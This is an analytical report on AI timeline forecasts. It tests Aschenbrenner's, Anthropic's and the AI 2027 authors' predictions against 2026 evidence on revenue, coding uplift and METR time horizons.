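Two of the three "on track" verdicts concern money, computing power and algorithms, inputs that grew about as fast as Aschenbrenner expected, or faster. That growth does not establish how many factors of ten in inputs it takes to get from an AI as capable as a smart high-school student to one as capable as an AI researcher. Someone could accept all his input figures and still think the gap is eight factors of ten instead of five. Davidson's range for a similar gap, from AI that can do a fifth of cognitive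 tasks to AI that can do all of them, was one to eight factors of ten.

A sceptic about 2027 would probably have expected much of this investment anyway. Suppose the inputs had a 90% chance of staying on trend if AI was going to do a researcher's job by 2027, and a 70% chance if it was not. Someone who initially gave the forecast a 20% chance of being right would raise that to only 24% on learning that the inputs had stayed on trend, but would have lowered it to about 8% if they had fallen behind. Staying on trend was therefore only weak evidence for Aschenbrenner's forecast, although falling behind would have been much stronger evidence against it.

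The remaining "on track" verdict is about what AI can do, and it depends on the standard used. Edison cites a score of about 83% on a benchmark of knowledge work, but would reverse the verdict if people still had to fix AI's work at the end of 2026. Harris found in March that the AI "drop-in coworker" had not arrived.

The test for 2027 itself is also looser than the forecast. Aschenbrenner predicted AI that could *fully* do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Edison's test requires only a "meaningful fraction" of research engineering, which had not yet been defined. If that fraction is set at a third, the forecast could pass at the end of 2027 while people still did most of the work.

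### Anthropic's "powerful AI"

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for a national AI plan. The accompanying announcement said the company expected "powerful AI" to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027, with intellectual capabilities "matching or exceeding that of Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines". In an earlier essay Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described millions of copies of such an AI, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

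Anthropic's confidence is hard to establish. Its announcement said "we expect", but the recommendations themselves said only that powerful AI "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027", and Amodei wrote in his essay that it might take much longer. One commenter on Redwood Research's analysis concluded that the date had become a slightly outdated company line, but Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had confirmed a similar timeline in September 2025. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%.

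One part of Amodei's description has already come true. Powerful AI was supposed to be able to prove unsolved mathematical theorems, and as Todd reports, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026 and seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems as well. But Anthropic forecast the whole set of abilities together, and Greenblatt's test of the forecast concerns work that AI could take over from people. He inferred that powerful AI should be able to:

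- automate AI research fully or almost fully, so that progress without people is at least as fast as it would be with them;
- take over nearly all the remote scientific work of any one company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to replace perhaps a quarter of such work in the United States at once.

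Greenblatt would call the forecast clearly wrong if AI obviously still could not do any of the three at the start of July 2027. That date is generous, since he reads "early 2027" as the first four months of the year. The condition is generous too, because the forecast would not count as clearly wrong if AI could automate its own research but not most office work, even though such AI would fall short of what Anthropic described. Employees of AI companies should be able to judge the first ability fairly easily. Outsiders might have to wait if a company kept its best model to itself, although Greenblatt expected strong public evidence soon after.

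### Why Greenblatt said 6%

In November 2025 Greenblatt estimated a probability of about 6% that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. His main reason was the trend in METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Extrapolating the trend to the end of 2026 gave a time horizon of 16 hours at 50% success and 3 hours at 80%. Replacing a company's engineers would require a much longer time horizon, because METR's tasks are tidier than real ones and METR compares AI with good engineers, not the best.

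He also doubted that partial automation would close the gap in time. Making engineers ten times as fast might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, less than the doubling that Anthropic uses as its threshold for accelerated progress. The last few skills needed for full automation might be especially hard to train, and powerful AI could take another one to four years after engineering was automated. A breakthrough might make up the difference, but he thought breakthroughs large enough to break the trend happened about once a decade.

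One commenter checked the 6% with Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates how likely a pattern is to continue from how long it has already lasted. After six years on trend, the chance of another year on trend is 7/8. The chance of a break within two years is then 1 − (7/8)², or about 23%. If half of all breaks are upward, the chance of an upward break is about 11 or 12%. Only some upward breaks would be large enough for Anthropic's forecast to come true, so 6% was reasonable on this crude estimate. The break would have to be very large. Greenblatt replied that the forecast required the time horizon to double in less than a month, while he expected it to double about every five and a half months.

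### The milestones, checked at the end of 2026

Greenblatt wanted evidence before July 2027, so he wrote the timeline he thought Anthropic should expect. He compressed the sequence of events in *AI 2027* to about 60% of its length, ending with powerful AI in March 2027. The speed-ups in the table are for research engineering, and the task lengths are for typical engineering work inside an AI company.

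| Date | Milestone | Evidence by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Engineers are 1.3 times as fast | About right: Anthropic's staff reported gains of 20–40% |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast; AI completes most one-day tasks | Probably met by April |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times as fast; AI completes most two-week tasks | Speed disputed; task length apparently not reached |
| September 2026 | About 5 times as fast; AI completes most tasks of many months | Speed uncertain; task length far off |
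| October or November 2026 | AI usually completes huge, easily checked programs from scratch | Nearly met by April |
| December 2026 | AI automates research engineering | No public evidence that it has |
| February 2027 | AI automates AI research | Not yet due |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI | Not yet due |

The entries for task length rest on a rough calculation. Todd reports that AI reached a three-hour time horizon at 80% success in April 2026, eight months ahead of Greenblatt's extrapolation, and that six hours by the end of the year looked on track. If the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons was the same as in that extrapolation, the 50% horizon was about 16 hours in April and would be about 32 in December. Greenblatt halves METR's figures to allow for the messier work inside companies, which gives one working day in April and two in December. The June milestone of two weeks is five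 times as long as the two days projected for December, and a three-month task is about thirty times as long.

It is harder to judge how much AI has sped up engineers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In April, Anthropic also published a figure of roughly fourfold for the productivity gain from its model Mythos Preview, which, taken at face value, would have met the June milestone early. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt questions what the figure means. He says he would radically shorten his timelines if it meant that the model was as valuable as having every technical employee put in four hours for each hour they now work. Cotra calculates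 that a company would need a labour uplift of between 4 and 9 times to double its pace of progress, so the September speed-up is credible if Anthropic's pace had doubled by the autumn. Engineers' speed could therefore be close to Greenblatt's schedule even though AI is far behind it on task length.

The milestone for huge programs turned out to be misleading. Greenblatt had placed it just before the automation of research engineering, but in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (April 2026), he reported that AI could already do months of work on such programs. Claude, for example, had written a C compiler almost entirely by itself. On software that is easy and inexpensive to check and needs few new ideas, he put the 50% time horizon at between a month and several years. That was about twenty times as long as on METR's tasks, and he had expected about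 four times.

He explains this by saying that AI can write tests for such a program and keep correcting its work until they pass, so its mistakes seldom matter for long. Most AI research is harder to check. Experiments can be expensive, and someone has to decide which are worth running. Greenblatt found that AI still chose poorly and that its judgement was improving more slowly than its other abilities. Success on the huge programs was therefore much weaker evidence of imminent automation than his timeline had implied.

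AI progressed faster in 2026 than Greenblatt had forecast. He had expected it to be roughly at the March milestone in December, but it seems to have reached that milestone by April. In February and March he had already raised his probability that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Progress was still slower than Anthropic's forecast seemed to require, at least in the length of tasks AI could complete.

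Anthropic never endorsed these milestones, which assume fairly smooth progress. A sudden breakthrough could still produce powerful AI after several of them had been missed. Meeting them would not have confirmed the forecast either. Greenblatt wrote in advance that if June 2026 matched the timeline, he would raise his probability of powerful AI by early 2027 to about 15%, so he would still have thought Anthropic was probably wrong. The increase from 6% to 15% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 2.8.

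### Eighteen months of forecasts compared

In a review published in October 2026, Todd compared what superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events), AI experts, the general public and the leaders of AI companies had expected over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public had expected much slower progress than occurred. Experts had also underestimated the pace, but by less. Company leaders had mostly overestimated it slightly, and Todd suggests that listeners should have taken their "six months" to mean six to 18 months.

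Most forecasters expected the 80% time horizon to reach three hours at the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion at the end of the year, but the two companies had passed that by July. Todd himself had predicted a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but the best model had reached 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054.

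Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* describes an earlier case, a 2022 tournament in which participants, especially superforecasters, underestimated how well language models would do on tests of mathematics and knowledge. But according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was also nearly right on several other benchmarks, though it was 20 percentage points too low on one for computer security. Todd also notes that most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

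Such a record is a reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a 2027 takeoff because superforecasters think it unlikely. It is weaker evidence that takeoff will come in 2027, partly because many of the errors had the same cause. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the previous year's faster progress would last, and that he often forecast a point halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so everyone who had hedged this way predicted too little progress on several measures at once. Those shared errors reflect a single surprise about the trend and do not show that progress will speed up again.

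The resolved questions also concern measures such as benchmark scores and revenue, which can rise a lot while people still do part of every job. Powerful AI would have to do the whole job. A group could therefore underestimate progress on every benchmark and still be right that full automation will take until the 2030s.

Todd's rule for adjusting company leaders' forecasts gives no clear answer either. Anthropic made its forecast about two years ahead. If the wait that leaders predict should be multiplied by one to three, as his example suggests, powerful AI could arrive any time from now until early 2031. If the wait should instead be extended by up to a year, powerful AI would arrive by early 2028. Eighteen months of short-range predictions cannot show which version is right. Under either version, Anthropic could miss the July 2027 deadline and still fit leaders' record of predicting progress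 only somewhat too early.

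## AI 2027 and the grading of its predictions

Greenblatt took his sequence of milestones from *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published on 3 April 2025. They filled the scenario with dates and figures so that people could check it later. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its predictions, estimated how fast events were moving compared with the scenario, and used that speed to work out a new takeoff date.

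### What the scenario expected, and when

The scenario follows a fictional company called OpenBrain, which leads the race to build advanced AI. In mid-2025, AI agents, which carry out tasks on a user's behalf, are impressive but unreliable. By the end of the year, OpenBrain has trained Agent-1, a model especially good at helping with AI research. OpenBrain's new datacentres will soon be able to train a model with about 500 times the computing power used for GPT-4. In early 2026, Agent-1 makes OpenBrain's algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without AI.

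In the AI 2027 scenario, by the end of 2026 AI has started to take some jobs, the job market for junior software engineers is in turmoil, and the stock market has risen 30% in a year. OpenBrain's revenue for the year is $35 billion, and AI's peak power use worldwide is 38 gigawatts.

In the AI 2027 scenario, takeoff spans the year 2027. In the AI Futures Project's milestone table for the scenario, a superhuman coder arrives in March and a superhuman AI researcher in August. A "superintelligent AI researcher", vastly better at AI research than the best human, follows in November and superintelligence in December. AI speeds up OpenBrain's algorithmic progress by a factor of three in January, four in March, ten in June and about 50 in September.

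AI 2027 is much more confident about the period up to the end of 2026, which it forecasts mostly by extrapolating trends in computing power, algorithms and benchmark scores. From 2027 the story depends on AI speeding up AI research, and the paper says that year's events could plausibly go up to about five times slower or faster. A takeoff of ten weeks or five years would fall within that range.

In the authors' forecasts, 2027 was the most likely year but not the median, partly because Kokotajlo's views changed during the writing. According to the AI Futures Project's history of its forecasts, his median for artificial general intelligence was 2027 from December 2022 until January 2025 and moved to 2028 in February 2025. By then it was too late to rewrite the whole story to happen a year later, according to a comment on *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*.

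### How the authors graded 2025

For each numerical prediction, the AI Futures Project estimated a pace multiplier. A multiplier of 1 means that the measure is moving as fast as in the scenario, and 0.5 means half as fast. For example, OpenAI's valuation was $300 billion when the scenario appeared. In the scenario, the leading company reached $500 billion two months later, in June 2025. OpenAI took about six months, reaching that figure in October, so the multiplier was roughly a third.

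| Measure | In the scenario | What happened | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% | Far behind |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion | Slightly ahead |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 | Well behind |
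| Time horizon at 80% success | A central run of the authors' April 2025 model | 1.04 times the predicted pace | On pace |
| Speed-up of AI software research from AI | Rising from the authors' April 2025 estimate | At the end of 2025, about where they had thought it was in April | Behind |
| Computing power | Steady growth, with much larger training runs | Growth as expected, but probably no training run larger than GPT-4.5's | Mostly on pace |

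The SWE-bench result is weak evidence that AI coding progress was slow overall. Other forecasters also overestimated scores on this benchmark, predicting 88% for the end of 2025 when the best score was 81%. Meanwhile, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was bringing in more than $500 million a year by September 2025, and its usage had grown more than tenfold in three months.

The time-horizon result depends on the choice of curve. The graph originally published contained an error. Measured against the curve on that graph, the same data give a pace of 0.66 instead of 1.04, which would mean AI progress was a third slower than predicted.

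The result for research speed has a different weakness. Nobody directly observes how much AI speeds up research, so the authors have to estimate it, and after publication they lowered their estimate for April 2025. AI was behind schedule in December under either estimate, but the revision changed its measured progress since April from almost none to some.

The authors averaged the results within each category of prediction and then across categories. They did this because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power, and they were less uncertain about how much computing power companies would have than about what AI could do with it. This method gave an overall pace between 58% and 66%, which they summarised as 65%. Without categories, the 15 predictions would have had a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The reason for using categories is sound, but the method also means that one unobservable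 quantity, the speed-up of research, can count as much as seven predictions about computing power.

They judged most of the scenario's qualitative claims for 2025 to be on pace. One exception was OpenBrain's lead over its rivals, which was three to nine months in the scenario. They estimated that the real gap between the leading American companies was no more than two months.

In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised its estimate of the overall pace from 65% to between 70% and 90%, with 75% as a working figure. Part of the rise may come from changes in method. The update dropped predictions that had expired, including the one about SWE-bench in mid-2025, and estimated the research speed-up separately for public models and for those that companies use internally. The rise therefore does not establish that AI progress itself sped up by that much.

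The largest error in August concerned public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey the authors used. In the comments on the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, one author accepted that this category perhaps should not affect a forecast of AI capabilities, since public attention does not make AI improve faster. Leaving it out would have made the projected takeoff date earlier.

The qualitative predictions for 2026 had mixed results. The authors thought their account of coding automation early in the year was very accurate, but China had not merged its AI companies into one national effort, which it starts to do in mid-2026 in the scenario. They also did not think Anthropic or OpenAI had reached the level of security that OpenBrain has in the scenario.

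An independent tracker divides the AI 2027 scenario into 53 predictions. By the spring of 2026 it listed 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. Another 13 were "emerging" and nine were not yet testable. The predictions that were confirmed, ahead or on track make up 51% of the total but 87% of those with a definite status, so the overall success rate depends mostly on how one counts the 22 undecided cases.

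The maintainer also noticed that risks were arriving before the capabilities expected to produce them. Most of the predicted capabilities were late, but Anthropic's Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities about a year before the scenario's Agent-2 becomes a comparable hacker. A single figure for pace does not show this variation. The variation also suggests that events may happen in a different order than in the scenario, which matters when someone uses the scenario to predict what comes next.

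### Converting the pace into a date

The authors stretch the scenario's calendar by dividing the time from April 2025 to an event by the pace, then adding the result to April 2025. They place full automation of coding in the scenario at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and superintelligence at the end of that year, 33 months after publication.

At 65% of the forecast pace, takeoff starts after 21/0.65 = 32 months, in December 2027, and ends after 33/0.65 = 51 months, in mid-2029. At 75%, it starts after 28 months, in August 2027, and ends after 44 months, in December 2028. Takeoff also lengthens, from 12 months to about 18 at 65% and 16 at 75%.

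| Pace relative to the scenario | Start, counting from January 2027 | Start, counting from March 2027 | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | March 2028 | June 2028 | November 2029 |
| 65% | December 2027 | March 2028 | June 2029 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2027 | December 2028 |
| 90% | March 2027 | May 2027 | April 2028 |

The third column uses the scenario's own date for the superhuman coder. At a pace of 65%, the two-month difference decides whether takeoff begins in 2027 or 2028. Takeoff begins before the end of 2027 if the pace is above 64% counting from January, or above 70% counting from March. February's range of 58–66% was therefore inconclusive about 2027. August's range of 70–90% favoured 2027 on either count, though only just at its low end.

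The calculation assumes that one multiplier applies to everything and will stay constant. The authors doubted this in February because they expected growth in training compute and research staff to slow. After adjusting for this slowdown with their newer model, they got a takeoff from mid-2028 to mid-2030 at the same 65% pace.

A constant multiplier is hardest to defend for 2027 itself. The 75% average pace comes from a period in which the scenario mostly follows existing trends, but the scenario's takeoff consists almost entirely of AI accelerating research. If the average was low because AI helped researchers less than expected in 2025, takeoff might be delayed by much more than the multiplier implies. If it was low because of company valuations or public attention, takeoff might hardly be delayed at all.

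The method also assumes that the indicators and milestones advance together as they do in the scenario. Revenue could stay on schedule while AI remained unable to replace a company's programmers, and the calculation would still produce a date for their replacement. Grading the predictions for 2025 and 2026 can show that AI 2027 was fairly accurate about the approach to takeoff. It does not test how fast AI would improve after automating coding, because in the scenario AI does not automate coding before 2027.

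### Errors in the model, and a new model

The authors also built a model of when a superhuman coder would arrive. In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of it. One of titotal's main objections was to the assumption that the time horizon would first double in 4.5 months and that each later doubling would take 10% less time than the one before. The authors gave this assumption about 40% of their probability.

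The total time for any number of doublings then has an upper limit:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 4.5/0.1 = 45 months.

The time horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, whether it starts at a few nanoseconds or 15 minutes. The forecast was therefore insensitive to current AI abilities and very sensitive to the figure of 10%. According to titotal, the forecast gave little justification for that figure and made no allowance for uncertainty in it. Other curves fitted the existing data equally well but gave time horizons of only months in 2030.

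Titotal also found that the published graph did not come from the model, and that the model implied a much larger speed-up of AI research since 2022 than one of its authors believed had occurred. In the authors' preferred version, the forecasters supplied their own estimates of the date that a curve fitted to benchmark data was meant to predict, and the simulation did not use the curve.

AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* accepts that the model had important limitations and "a few outright errors". After AI Futures Project addressed the problems that titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, had raised, the median date with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The response still disagrees with most of the critique and denies that the model was "bad". It argues that intuition combined with a model is better than intuition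 alone, and that the corrected version still leaves a substantial chance of an early date.

Lifland already distrusted the model enough to put the superhuman coder in 2030, so the corrections did not overturn Lifland's own forecast. But they moved the model's median by 27 months without any new information about AI. That is longer than the time between the scenario's publication and the start of its takeoff. If events ran a few months ahead of or behind such a model, an observer would learn little about whether its date was right.

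FutureSearch, a forecasting company that helped with the timeline forecast, disagreed with the dates from the beginning. In *Where the AI 2027 Report Gets It Wrong on Superintelligence Timelines* (2025), its forecasters expected the same developments to come much later, if they happened as described. They pointed out that real experiments can take weeks, months or years, and that programmers need extensive knowledge of their organisation and the world. They also doubted that a leading company would devote most of its resources to AI for internal use when it could sell to consumers. A slower takeoff would give governments more time to intervene.

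These are good reasons for caution. Two of them, the experiments and the need for context, are directly relevant to how much automated coding would speed up research. But FutureSearch's article gives no alternative dates. "Much later" than 2027 could mean 2030 or 2045, so a result in 2027 could show that the scenario was too fast, but not that FutureSearch's forecasters had the better estimate.

In December 2025 the authors replaced their old model with the AI Futures Model. It first extrapolates the time horizon to the level at which AI could replace a company's coders, accounting for slower growth in computing power and staff and for AI's help with research. After coding is automated, the pace of progress depends increasingly on research taste. Once AI matches the best human researchers at that too, the model simulates AI improving itself without human researchers.

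With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 in the old model to December 2031 in the new one. Most of the delay came from revised assumptions about research, and rather little from observed AI progress. The AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller boost from partly automated research, one to slower growth in computing power and staff, and one to the computing power that experiments need. The remaining year came from new parameter estimates, including 0.6 years because the time horizon had grown more slowly than the old settings predicted.

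The new model also has a slower takeoff. In the old one, each doubling of the research speed-up took about 0.7 times as long as the previous doubling. If the first took six months, all the doublings together would take no more than 20 months, since 6/(1 − 0.7) = 20. In practice, the process would keep accelerating until it approached the limits of intelligence. In the new model's median case, each doubling would take 1.2 times as long as the last if only research taste improved, so progress would slow down unless the company also obtained more computing power.

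The uncertainty is large, however. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster through improvements in taste alone, and in 17% they do so at least as quickly as in the old model. When the new model came out, Kokotajlo did not expect much evidence about takeoff speed to appear during 2026 and thought disputes about how to model it mattered more. On that view, forecasters could agree by the end of 2026 about when coding would be automated and still disagree about whether an explosion would follow.

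### Forecasts that keep moving

Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their forecasts later during 2025. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was the end of 2030 and Lifland's was January 2035. Later in 2026, they moved their medians for an Automated Coder earlier.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median for an Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2025–26 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
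| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

In April, Kokotajlo and colleagues said that coding agents had improved faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. Recent models had kept the time horizon on its fast trend, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

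The August revision was smaller and added two ways of estimating the date, one from revenue and the other from coding uplift, which is labour uplift for coding alone. The authors prefer the second. They assume that coding uplift minus one grows exponentially, so that an uplift of 1, which means no help, counts as zero.

Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2 in August, that its excess over 1 was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess would have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19 ≈ 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in May 2028. If uplift was already 4, as Anthropic's staff reported in an April survey, the wait is only 13 months. If it was 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that METR thought was biased downward, the wait is 33 months. The forecast therefore moves by more than a year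 and a half depending on which estimate of current uplift is used.

The three methods gave similar dates when entered into the full model, and Kokotajlo took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement justifies only a modest increase in confidence, because the same people chose the settings for all three methods. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says they tried not to look at the results first but may still have been subconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. Lifland did see the output of the simple uplift calculation before choosing the settings for uplift.

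Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice. The revisions have gone in both directions. If they had always moved the date later by about as much time as had passed, the forecast would have seemed impossible to refute. Later readers can still score the April 2025 version, whatever its authors believed in August 2026.

It also helps that Kokotajlo wrote down in December 2025 what would change the forecast. Revenue growth of fourfold or more in 2026 would point to earlier dates, and growth of twofold or less to later ones. Continued benchmark trends would also point to earlier dates, though Kokotajlo thought a slowdown within a year or two was more likely. The April revision mostly followed those rules. The December post also mentioned private information and said that Kokotajlo expected the next revision to be towards earlier dates. This was odd, because someone who expects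 to move a forecast in a particular direction should normally move it straight away.

The objection that the forecast has become impossible to refute is stronger when the forecasters change their assumptions as well as their estimates. Lowering the requirement for automating coding brings the date forward even if AI's abilities haven't changed. A new model can move the date by years, as the December model did. The forecasters also adopted their condition about the fastest feasible development only in August. Some of them had already been assuming it, though their supporting material had implied the opposite. These changes may all be improvements, but each gives supporters a way to explain a missed date, and critics can hold the forecasters only to a particular version of the forecast and its assumptions.

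The width of the forecasts is a greater obstacle to grading them than the revisions. In the August chart, which the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reproduces, Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2027 and 90% by April 2030. Lifland's corresponding dates are June 2027 and October 2070. A third author, Brendan Halstead, has a median of January 2029 and a range from January 2027 to January 2050. All three thought it most likely that no Automated Coder would exist at the end of 2026, so that outcome would require little change to their forecasts. If there were still none by 2030, that would be strong evidence against Kokotajlo's forecast, but Lifland's could remain plausible for decades.

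Even a clear result in 2027 would only partly decide between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts. Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance that an Automated Coder would arrive by November 2027, and Lifland gave at least 10%. If it arrives by then, the result would favour Kokotajlo's forecast by a factor of five at most. If it does not, the result would favour Lifland's by a factor of 1.8 at most.

So far, the evidence from 2026 has not brought the two men's forecasts closer together. Their medians for an Automated Coder were a little over two years apart in the winter, two years in April and a little over two years in August. They use the same model and have seen much the same data, which moved both forecasts by similar amounts. When a reader asked in the comments of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* which milestones would resolve the difference, Lifland agreed that the lack of convergence was somewhat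 concerning but did not name any milestones.

### What the authors expected to know by the end of 2026

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project guessed that the end of the year would be too early for high confidence about a takeoff in 2027. It also gave values for most of the indicators it planned to watch that would match the AI 2027 scenario.

Revenue is the easiest prediction to check. To match the scenario, the leading company had to reach annualised revenue of $55 billion by the end of 2026. Annualised revenue is the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve, so this figure is compatible with the story's $35 billion for OpenBrain, which is a total for the year. Revenue that rose steadily from an annualised $18 billion to $55 billion would add up to about $33 billion over the year. Todd's figure for OpenAI and Anthropic combined in July is $100 billion, so the larger of the two had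 at least $50 billion. The leading company had therefore nearly reached or already passed the scenario's figure with five months left.

The $2.5 trillion valuation in the scenario adds less information because a valuation depends on what investors expect AI to become, and those investors may have read the same forecasts.

The time horizon is far below the scenario's path. In a central run of the April 2025 model, the 80% time horizon reached about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. In a run of the newer model adjusted to the scenario's speed, it reached about a year. The six hours that Todd projected for December would be a twentieth of the lower figure, more than four doublings short. At Kokotajlo's estimate of four months per doubling, AI would not reach 120 hours until the spring of 2028.

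The shortfall is compatible with February's finding that the time horizon was on pace, because the scenario's curve gets steeper. To go from three hours in April to 120 in December, the time horizon would have had to double every six weeks. A measure can match the scenario for a year and then fall far behind within months, which is another reason not to rely on a constant pace. The shortfall is evidence against an Automated Coder arriving in early 2027, and weaker evidence against one arriving at the end of that year. How strong this evidence is depends on how long a time horizon such a system needs.

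In the scenario, AI speeds up algorithmic progress by a factor of 1.9 at the end of 2026. Most of the available estimates are for labour rather than algorithmic progress. In the simple model of research given earlier, where labour and compute are equally important, a speed-up of 1.9 requires a labour uplift of 1.9², or about 3.6. Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7 for all AI research labour, which the authors cited in August, would speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only about 1.3. The fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff reported would be enough if it applied to all their research, but the survey was about coding.

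Cotra estimates that a company whose overall pace of progress had doubled would exceed the scenario's value. If Anthropic had doubled its pace by the autumn, as some evidence from inside the company suggests, it met the value on time; otherwise, it probably missed the value by a wide margin.

The authors registered no predictions for most other benchmarks, which did not exist when they wrote the scenario. Of the remaining measures, revenue is on or ahead of schedule, the time horizon is well behind, and outsiders cannot measure the research speed-up. In November the authors came to think takeoff in 2027 was much more likely, mainly because of an estimate of the research speed-up at one company.

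## METR's time horizon as a clock for takeoff

In April 2026 Kokotajlo and colleagues considered METR's time horizon the best single piece of evidence about when AI will automate coding. By August they preferred coding uplift, partly because nobody knows how long a time horizon an Automated Coder would need. Without that number, we can't use the time horizon trend to date takeoff, even if the trend is perfectly steady.

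### How METR measures it

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person rather than the AI. Most of METR's tasks are software work, such as writing a function or training a classifier, and a program scores the results. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) explains that about four software engineers typically attempt each task, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. For 29% of the tasks, METR lacked enough valid times and used an expert's figure instead.

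Each AI then attempts each task, usually eight times, and passes or fails. METR fits a curve to the results. The formula in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) is equivalent to

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the length of the task. When t equals h the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Solving for an 80% chance gives a time horizon of h × (1/4)^(1/β). With h at 27 hours and β at 0.9, for example, the 80% time horizon is about 5.8 hours.

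In March 2025, METR first estimated that the 50% time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of tasks and found a doubling time of 131 days for models released since 2023 and 89 days for those released since 2024.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) reports that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. The best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. This is close to Cotra's January forecast of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40 (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). By March she thought her forecast was much too low, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. But METR has changed its tasks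 since then, so the close match may be partly luck.

The change of tasks also makes it risky to calculate a growth rate from the headline figures. At the end of 2025 the leading model was Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the older tasks. Going from there to 27 hours in about a year would mean a doubling every five months. METR's estimate of 3.6 months is better, because the five-month figure compares results from two different tests.

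### From hours to a date

Suppose an Automated Coder needs a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours, about one working year. Reaching that from 27 hours takes log₂(2,000/27), or about 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 22 months, until the autumn of 2028. At seven months per doubling, it would take 43 months, until the middle of 2030. Tripling the threshold would add 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the faster rate.

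A threshold of 2,000 hours is a guess, but there are reasons to choose a number of that size. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post*, a critique from 2025, points out that time horizons at 80% success are about a fifth as long as those at 50%. It also describes an experiment in which METR gave outside contractors tasks that its own staff had already done on the job. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long because they did not know the context. The people who time METR's tasks also lack context, so a 27-hour task might take only a few hours for an employee who knows the code.

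A reader objected in the comments that the handicap shrinks as tasks get longer, because a newcomer has time to learn, and thought a factor of two to four was more realistic for a month of work. If an AI has to do an experienced employee's month of work (about 167 hours) 80% of the time, that range implies a 50% time horizon of roughly 1,700 to 3,300 hours. The critique's own factor of ten for context would raise it to over 8,000 hours. Both estimates start from a month of work, and nobody has shown that this is the right length.

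Kokotajlo has used a stricter threshold than a 50% time horizon of 2,000 hours. His median requirement for an Automated Coder is an 80% time horizon of one year. Before April, it was three years. Lowering it removed 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the doubling time he then assumed. His median date moved by about a year and a half in that update, so roughly a third of the change could have come from the lower threshold, which was a judgement rather than a measurement.

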